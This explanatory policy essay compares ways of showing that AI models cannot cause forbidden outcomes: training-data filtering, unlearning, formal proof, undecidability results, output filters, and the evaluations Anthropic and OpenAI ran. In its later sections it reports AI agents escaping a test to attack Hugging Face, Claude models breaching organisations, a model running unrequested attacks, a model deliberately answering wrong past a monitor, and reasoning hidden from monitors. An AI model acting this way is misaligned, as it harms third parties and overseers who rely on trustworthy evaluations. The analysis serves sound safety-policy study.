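Filtering a model's training data cannot remove what the model reads later. The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a filtered chatbot with web search could look up some of what its developer had deleted. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the page without the model. That limits how much the model helps, but it might still explain a page that a beginner could not understand. A company could also take advantage of this by giving vetted scientists a version connected to a database of the missing material.

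A filter also cannot remove what a capable model could work out from ordinary biology, and the models in these experiments were too weak to test for that.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering training data seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without precise knowledge. Developers would probably struggle to prevent deception this way, since novels, histories and newspapers are full of it.

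### Unlearning after training

Training a large model again from scratch is expensive, so developers would prefer to remove knowledge from the model they already have, which researchers call unlearning. A related method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that only dangerous subjects scramble its internal activity. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when people could only ask the model questions. It worked better than filtering at stopping the model from using a dangerous passage that someone had supplied.

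Retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the new material had nothing to do with biology. A business that retrained such a model on its own documents could therefore accidentally remove the protection. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood both retraining and passages supplied to the model.

Jain and colleagues (2023) found that retraining usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. Rathi and Radford likewise consider it extremely hard to remove an ability once a model has it, and found filtering training data ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on false biology, scores on the dangerous subjects often rose, perhaps because the training made the models better at guessing.

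*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a compromise in which developers direct dangerous knowledge into a reserved set of parameters during training and then delete those parameters. Knowledge from unlabelled dangerous text mostly ends up in the same parameters, so the method handles documents the labellers missed better than filtering does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists unlearning that survives retraining as a priority.

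In the biological example, filtering would strengthen the company's claim that its model is unable to help. But the company would still have to support that claim with tests, because no theorem connects the documents it deleted to what the model can do.

### Proving what software cannot do

The council at the World Economic Forum called formal proof the "gold standard" for establishing the properties of software. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, express the safety of a program P as

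∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

In words, for every input x and every number of steps s, the program has not broken the rule after running on x for s steps. Testing can disprove this statement by finding one violation, but it cannot prove the statement, however many tests the program passes.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. Suppose a red line forbids an AI agent from running more than five copies of itself, and a small launcher program starts every copy. The launcher starts a new copy only if fewer than five are running. One copy is running at the beginning, so the rule holds then. Starting a copy can raise the count to five at most, and stopping one lowers it. If the rule holds before a step, it also holds after it, so it always holds, whatever the agent asks for.

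This proof does not require anyone to understand the agent. It holds even if the agent is deceptive, as long as the agent cannot start copies without the launcher. Engineers have proved much more complicated properties of ordinary software. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished verifying seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. A large language model has billions of parameters, and no programmer chose any of them for a stated purpose, so engineers have much less to base a proof on.

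AI may make proofs easier to produce. In October 2026 OpenAI published about 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that the program Lean can check. Kang and Kim note that finding a proof of safety involves the same kind of search. But AI systems have also found flaws in Lean itself, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to "prove" a false statement. Lean's developers fixed the flaws, but an AI developer that relied on such proofs would want a second, independent checker.

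*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include Russell and Bengio, would extend verification from software to its effects on the world. It requires three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states the property the system must have
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model

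The world model can leave out irrelevant details, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should err on the side of including things that could not really happen.

Building a model that cannot produce a prohibited outcome is still mostly a research programme. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to early results in which AI systems learned world models with measurable errors, but presents combining learning with verification as a vision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in memory, planning or control can still lead to unsafe decisions.

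### Writing the outcome in mathematics

The launcher's rule is easy to state because starting a copy is an event inside a computer. To prove that a model never enables anyone to make a biological weapon, which happens outside the computer, the company would need a formula for calculating whether a particular reader could succeed after receiving the model's answer. That depends on the reader's training, equipment, patience and colleagues. Biologists have no such formula and no safe way to check one.

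The company could prove something narrower. For example, it could list dangerous genetic sequences and have a small program block any answer that contains one. Engineers could verify that program, but the guarantee would cover only the listed sequences, in the forms the program recognises. Even if the program worked perfectly, the model could still give a beginner excellent laboratory advice.

Even a proof about software depends on assumptions. Kang and Kim identify four: that the proof checker works, that the underlying mathematics is consistent, that the definitions mean what people intended, and that the mathematical description matches the real system. The last assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and attacked Hugging Face. The agents' enclosure had been tested on the assumption that one component only fetched software packages, but it could also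 send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Somebody would have to test assumptions like this one, even though Russell said in his talk that a system built correctly would not need testing.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers argue that nobody could guarantee safety even with a perfect specification. Their arguments build on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can predict how every program will behave. Suppose a company had a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever break a certain rule. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, breaks the rule if the checker answers "safe", and does nothing if it answers "unsafe". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

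*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to a superintelligence assumed to be able to run any possible program on input as complex as the state of the world. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) made the argument for AI models in general. The paper showed that even with a perfect judge of individual outputs, no procedure could determine whether an arbitrary model would always satisfy that judge.

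*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and breaks the rule if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. No regulator can certify this program today, but regulators don't need to certify arbitrary programs, because developers can submit ones that are easier to analyse.

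Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work without classifying every program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The Linux operating system already does something similar. It admits certain extensions to its core only if a verifier can establish that they are safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

Undecidability is therefore a much smaller problem than it first appears for a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers. The regulator refuses any system without a proof, so some safe systems stay off the market, but the theorem does not force the regulator to approve a dangerous one. Melo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend building models from parts and operations that engineers have already proved safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier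 can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity, and also treats this limit as a reason to move towards proofs.

Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory and time. A language model that can write only a fixed number of tokens always stops, so in principle somebody could check every prompt. In practice, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check even though every run ends. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit must, for some programs, run for about as long as the limit. Melo and colleagues add that an agent that runs a model repeatedly may never stop unless its developer limits the number of steps.

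These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random. Of those he could classify, only 1.6% broke the safety rule, and running each program for 128 steps caught every violation. The hard cases were mostly programs designed to be hard. This is reassuring for routine software, but less so for a model whose users are trying to make it fail.

### Filters outside the model

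Melo and colleagues describe a simple way to guarantee safety without understanding the model. A separate judge checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. If the judge is perfect, the system is safe by construction, whatever the model produces.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines how good such a judge can be. Its main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model with harmful prompts that a prompt filter cannot distinguish from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings, and that certain cryptographic puzzles take a minimum time to solve.

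Another of their theorems covers filters that read the answers. The filter can run for longer than the model, but the theorem assumes that harm is difficult to recognise from the text. Under the same cryptographic assumption, some model can then produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones.

Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses become real ones. They cite a thief who took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016 by exploiting a flaw that had seemed theoretical. They conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe.

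The theorems prove something narrower. They show that some models defeat every filter of a certain kind, but they do not estimate how often a filter would fail on the model in the biological example. They also do not apply to a developer that knows how it trained its model, a developer whose filter can read the model's internal activity, or a service that accepts only a short menu of requests. But a company cannot claim that a fast filter would make every model safe. The theorem about answers also raises a concern about the biological rule, because experts already disagree about which answers are harmful.

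### When anyone can download the model

A proof about a model applies only to that model. If a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can retrain the model, and the proof may not apply to the new version. Users can also run the model without the company's filters, and the company cannot monitor or recall the copies.

Once a model is published, users should find it harder to restore missing knowledge than to remove refusals, because they have to teach the model something new. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of filtering on specialised biology models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models'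 predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered models' predictions. On other proteins, the filtered models improved as much as the unfiltered ones. However, most of the effect came from one family of viruses, and for several others the researchers could not confirm any loss.

Retraining restored the missing abilities in even the largest model for no more than about $80 of computing time. By a standard estimate, that is less than 0.5% of the computation used in the original training. The cost rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, if suitable data were available.

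The data may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good retraining data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. The biology texts in their tests were fairly harmless, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Filtering can therefore hold back a novice who has neither the data nor the skill to retrain a model, but it is much weaker against a trained team. For a model that people can download, filtering is better suited to meeting a rule about novices than one about experts.

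Russell has proposed computers that run only software with a proof of safety. In principle, they would stop modified copies too. This would work only if almost every powerful computer had the necessary hardware, so a developer cannot rely on it today.

### Harmless answers that add up

A model can also contribute to a forbidden outcome without giving a forbidden answer, because answers that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. The same problem arises in privacy. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode are together enough to single out 87% of Americans, though each fact alone applies to a great many people.

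Technical help can accumulate in the same way. A student might reasonably ask any one of a hundred biology questions, but together the answers might give someone a capability that no responsible expert would have provided all at once. Proving that each answer is harmless does not prove that the full set is harmless. The specification would have to cover everything a person learns, but a developer sees only the person's conversations with its own model, not what they learn from books, colleagues or other companies' models.

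Researchers have a partial solution for databases. They can measure how much each answer reveals about any individual and add up the amounts, so the owner can stop answering once the total reaches a limit. Biologists have no comparable unit for progress towards a weapon. A developer could avoid the problem by removing the whole subject from its model, but then the model couldn't help medical students and vaccine researchers with that subject either.

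### Which outcomes suit construction

The outcomes that suit proof are mostly different from those that suit filtering, as the table shows.

| Forbidden outcome | Could engineers prove that it will not happen? | Would removing training data help? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself without permission | Yes, if it can start copies only through software they have verified | Little, because copying files is ordinary computing |
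| An agent breaks into other computers | Partly, by proving that it can connect only to approved machines | Little, because programmers and defenders need the same knowledge |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | No, because the outcome depends on people and laboratories | Yes, although retraining or supplied information can reverse it |
| A model helps someone carry out a cyberattack | No, because the user acts outside the developer's system | Little, without making the model worse at programming |
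| A model deceives people or seeks undue power | No, because nobody has an adequate mathematical definition | Little, because these are tendencies more than knowledge |

Unauthorised copying is the best candidate for prevention by design, because it happens inside a computer and engineers can verify a small launcher program without understanding the model that uses it. Limits on which machines an agent can connect to are nearly as suitable, although an approved machine may have weaknesses. Both guarantees depend on the developer keeping control of the model, so neither would hold if people could download it.

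The biological rule is poorly suited to proof but probably the best suited to filtering, because much of the relevant knowledge is specialised enough to remove. The company could offer good evidence that its model lacks this knowledge and that adding it would take effort, but it could not guarantee what a determined person would do with the model.

Deception and power-seeking are the hardest behaviours to rule out by construction, because engineers can neither define them precisely nor find the documents from which a model learns them. A developer would have to rely on tests, which a deceptive model might recognise. But a verified launcher would still limit a deceptive model to five copies, so construction can reduce the damage from behaviour that it cannot prevent.

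## What have developers been able to show so far?

No developer has yet shown that a leading language model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly said they could not rule out this danger in a model, and have released the model with the safeguards they would use if the danger were real. The company in the biological example also has inconclusive test results, and it could do the same instead of withholding its model.

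### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model it released before Claude Opus 4 had ASL-2 protection, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending it against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated attackers other than governments. A model needs ASL-3 unless Anthropic has established that it is far enough below a stated capability threshold, so the burden of proof is on Anthropic.

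Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the new model did, and applied ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the evidence, which included expert red-teaming, virology questions and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Scores had risen, and Anthropic later said it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift for people with a basic scientific education. None of these tests showed that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help.

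Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections the company applied to Opus 4. Anthropic added classifiers, which check what users ask and what the model answers, and paid outsiders who found ways past them. It also adopted more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its computers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a model. Anthropic wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably extract long sequences of help with a weapon, but did not promise to block every dangerous fact. It expected people to find new jailbreaks, and kept the option of removing the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

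OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the product's safety report, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but would treat it as High.

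ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It beat them at correcting laboratory procedures but scored below the median expert. Seven outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but that beginners would still lack practical skills and judgement. The model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

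SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested the product. The product answered four of ten questions that required an extensive literature search, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But partway through the testing, the product apparently began to answer after a single short step of reasoning, which lowered its scores on other questions. Low scores on those questions are therefore poor evidence that it lacked an ability.

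OpenAI explained that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold, which is a sensible response to the problem of compounding increases. It trained the product to refuse suspicious requests and had experts review those that its systems flagged. A member of OpenAI's staff said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without comprehensive safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The next month, OpenAI used almost the same wording about GPT-5.

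Outsiders could not check all of these safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique posted the week after the release, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it had adopted the security controls for its High level. It added that a claim to have done so would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside", partly because the standard was vague.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds with known weapons. Anthropic left a similar question open for Opus 4. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the policy, Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1 because it gave specific advice that saved even experts a lot of time.

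Anthropic has changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. In April 2026, it conceded that, read literally, the threshold covered many existing models. The revision came with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams that already had expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test is much more demanding.

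In June 2026 Anthropic applied the new wording to Claude Mythos 5. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The finding about well-resourced attackers might have been enough to cross CB-2 under the old description, although a model could help a rich team without helping a moderately resourced one. The finding would also be hard to reconcile with a law like the expert draft, which prohibits any model that can significantly help a trained team make an exceptionally dangerous biological weapon. Anthropic had good reason to replace the old threshold, which was too broad. But it settled the new wording only weeks before publishing a close decision under it, and a regulator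 would not normally let a company both set the wording and make the decision.

Few outsiders have checked the CB-2 finding. In its summary, Anthropic cites testing by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, but to support a different conclusion. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence about the later Mythos 5.1 and noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The most recent automated CB-2 test that its reviewers knew of was in the Opus 4.8 report in May. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic adopted protective measures for both thresholds even though it had found that Mythos 5 crossed only one.

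Anthropic reached the same pair of conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. According to its transparency site, it later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same protections. These protections had been an exceptional precaution in May 2025 but were now routine. Anthropic said the less capable Sonnet 5 gave "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but that this was uncertain.

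### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most of this evidence comes from written tests and expert opinion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial was more a test of the models' ability than of their safeguards.

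For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that resembled making a virus from its genetic code: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

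Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, although that gap could be due to chance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

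The researchers had expected more people to finish the core sequence. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would do so. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. For the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may be unable to recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

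Suppose a regulator used this trial to apply the novice draft, which prohibits a model that doubles a beginner's chance of making a biological weapon. The government would lose if it had the burden of proof, because the interval includes the possibility that the model has no effect, and the developer would probably lose if it had the burden, because the interval also includes a doubling. If we fit a bell curve to the interval on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 13%. A regulator who required 85% confidence could therefore accept the developer's evidence, while one who required 95% would reject it.

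The estimate is imprecise because only nine people finished the core sequence. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a model made no difference, and 6.6% of people succeeded with or without it, a trial would need about 500 people per group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling.

Even a trial with 1,000 people would not fully answer the regulator's question. The laboratory made the work easier by supplying equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But the volunteers could not study at home and had only four hours of training in how to use AI, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also tested models that companies have since replaced, and nobody appears to have published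 a comparable laboratory trial of the models released in 2026.

### What OpenAI found about Astra's biology

Developers still rely heavily on written tests for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests that OpenAI used to decide whether Astra should count as High in biology. OpenAI set the warning levels using human experts' scores. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated its scores by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

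| What the test covers | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeded the warning level on three tests, but on the test of practical knowledge it did so only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Counting them this way resolves doubt against the developer, as a rule requiring proof of safety would. OpenAI again called its High rating precautionary and said laboratory studies might eventually change it. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to expect they could, because good test scores in 2025 did not lead to large gains for novices.

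OpenAI was more definite about its higher biological level, Critical, which covers helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat or completing the whole process without human help. Astra scored below the warning level on all four tests of predicting the results of biological experiments, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But it said the warning levels were preliminary and most were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 experts.

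OpenAI notes that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so low scores cannot show that the model lacks an ability. Astra can also hide what it knows when testers tell it to. In one such test, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

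### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's findings about Astra's hacking ability went further, because in less than a month the company moved from doubt to declaring the danger real. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

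On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the doubts about Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face as reasons for stronger safeguards.

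OpenAI then tested Astra on real software and reported that the model found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and broke through its defences after 29 hours. OpenAI's experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account. The experts supervised for safety but gave no advice. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical.

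Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, got less conclusive results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests, which outsiders can't repeat because OpenAI is withholding the names of the products until their makers can fix the flaws. The rating is still credible because OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer a lower one, but a finding of safety from the same company would need more outside support.

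OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it limited the most advanced hacking functions to approved users. On one set of tasks, each requiring a working demonstration of a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard settings and 92% under the settings for approved security workers. A rule about behaviour could therefore permit the standard version even if a rule about abilities would forbid both versions.

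Evidence for the safeguards is weaker than evidence for the ability. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search, which could read the model's private reasoning, found new jailbreaks, and the company then took measures against them. OpenAI considers it likely that universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find. Given that view, it could not satisfy a rule that required it to rule them out.

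### Break-ins during developers' own tests

Russell's red lines included breaking into other computer systems. This rule should be easier for a regulator to enforce than the biological one, because an intrusion is a definite event that may leave records. In 2026, AI agents broke into other systems during developers' own tests.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report on the incident. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

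OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved as Critical. Astra played no part in the attack, and OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High or below. A rating below Critical evidently does not show that a model will stay out of other people's computers. OpenAI later said that tests it ran after the attack indicated the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. Even if so, the agents were taking part in an internal test, so a law that applied only to public releases would not have covered them. The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023 had anticipated this problem when they asked developers of the most advanced models to demonstrate compliance during training as well.

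On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had already called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks in June. In July it repeated its assessment that the related model Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk".

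The break-ins do not necessarily contradict that assessment, because a model that is trying to follow instructions may still attack a real company if its testers have connected it to the wrong network. But an outcome-based prohibition would apply whether the fault lay in the model or in the test, because the victim suffers the same intrusion. A developer that had promised to prevent that outcome would also have to show that its test arrangements were safe.

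After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI created a test from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation and added decoy targets that the model was not supposed to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra never did, so the company seemed to have fixed the problem.

The UK AI Security Institute got a different result when it tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this difference may reflect skill, since Sol may have started attacks that it could not finish. But a developer relying only on the decoy test would have wrongly concluded that Astra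 stays within its instructions. OpenAI had already cautioned on September 9 that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The institute had also assessed how easily people could monitor Astra. It found that Astra could do much more reasoning than Sol without writing it down, which might help it evade monitors. The institute did not have time to test whether Astra did so in longer tasks, so even a government evaluator with early access could leave an important question open.

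### If the law had required developers to rule the danger out

If the law had required developers to prove that a model could not help novices, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 would all have stayed off the market in 2025. So would the later models that Anthropic treats as CB-1 and OpenAI treats as High. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave novices only modest help, so the law would have kept some of these products off the market because of a danger that was probably small. But nobody had that evidence when the companies released them.

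Astra's hacking ability doesn't raise the same problem of proof, because OpenAI itself says that Astra can attack well-protected targets without help. That comes very close to what the scientists in Beijing wanted to prohibit, which was any system that can independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. A regulator who applied that red line would probably have refused the release even if the burden of proof had been on the government.

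A law would also change what companies are willing to say. A company that "cannot rule out" a danger now adds safeguards and continues with its release, so it loses fairly little by being candid. If that admission kept a product off the market, the company's staff would be under pressure to judge the evidence good enough or define the danger more narrowly. Anthropic's revision of CB-2 shows how much can depend on the definition, even if the company revised it for good reasons. Regulators therefore could not simply attach a ban to companies' present statements. Someone other than the companies would have to set the threshold and judge the evidence.

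Developers would have a better chance of showing compliance with a rule about uplift from the model as released, because they could count their safeguards. But the evidence for those safeguards varies with who writes the test. In OpenAI's own evaluation, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological prompts. SecureBio used its own questions and found that Astra, with safeguards, refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two sets of questions are not equivalent, and some of the answers Astra gave SecureBio may have been fairly harmless. Before deciding whether either figure met the burden of proof, a regulator would need to know which questions resembled those a real attacker would ask.

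Better evidence would also take time. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5 in July, so an eight-week trial that began when Mythos 5 was released would have ended after Opus 5 went on sale. If a rule required such a trial before release, the pace of laboratory work would limit how often a developer could release a more capable model.

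## How does the approach compare with capability thresholds and bright-line limits?

Proof of compliance can take months to produce, and experts may still disagree about it. Supporters of thresholds and bans think governments could get much of the same protection by checking something simpler, such as how much computing power went into a model, how it scored on agreed tests, or whether it belongs to a banned class.

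### Counting the computation

A compute threshold imposes duties on the developer of any model that took more than a stated number of operations to train. The developer can work out the number before it starts. Training a standard language model takes about

6 × parameters × training tokens

operations, because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token and four more when it learns from it. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8 × 10^25. An official can compare that figure with the developer's hardware. At typical efficiency, the run would occupy 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about three months.

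*Taking control* argues that checking compliance with a compute limit would be practical because only a few data centres have enough specialised chips to train the largest models. These chips differ from the ones in home computers, so inspectors could watch a small number of sites and leave most AI research alone. A compute limit also applies before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of a finished model may come too late to prevent it from escaping or a thief from copying it.

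A compute threshold would apply to a developer that spent 10^26 operations on a model, even if the model knew no biology. More worryingly, developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would halve three times in two years, so a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that had taken 8 × 10^25.

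Specialised models may need even less compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the figure to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, the set of proposals from Berkeley, adds that there is no standard way to measure compute. Developers could disagree, for example, about whether to count the operations an older model used to write the training data.

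### Measuring abilities and risks

A capability threshold ties a developer's duties to what its model can do, regardless of the model's size. Supporters also expect the threshold to make developers prepare safeguards before they need them, and there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), says the policy pushed it to build better filters against biological misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the RSP's first version.

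Whether such a threshold favours the developer can depend on how trial results are compared with it. The Berkeley recommendations distinguish between comparing the threshold with the average result of an uplift trial and comparing it with the upper end of the confidence interval. If the threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success, the models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues pass under the first method and fail under the second. The recommendations would then call for the developer to run a larger trial. A capability threshold that uses the second method comes close to affirmative safety, because unclear evidence counts against the developer.

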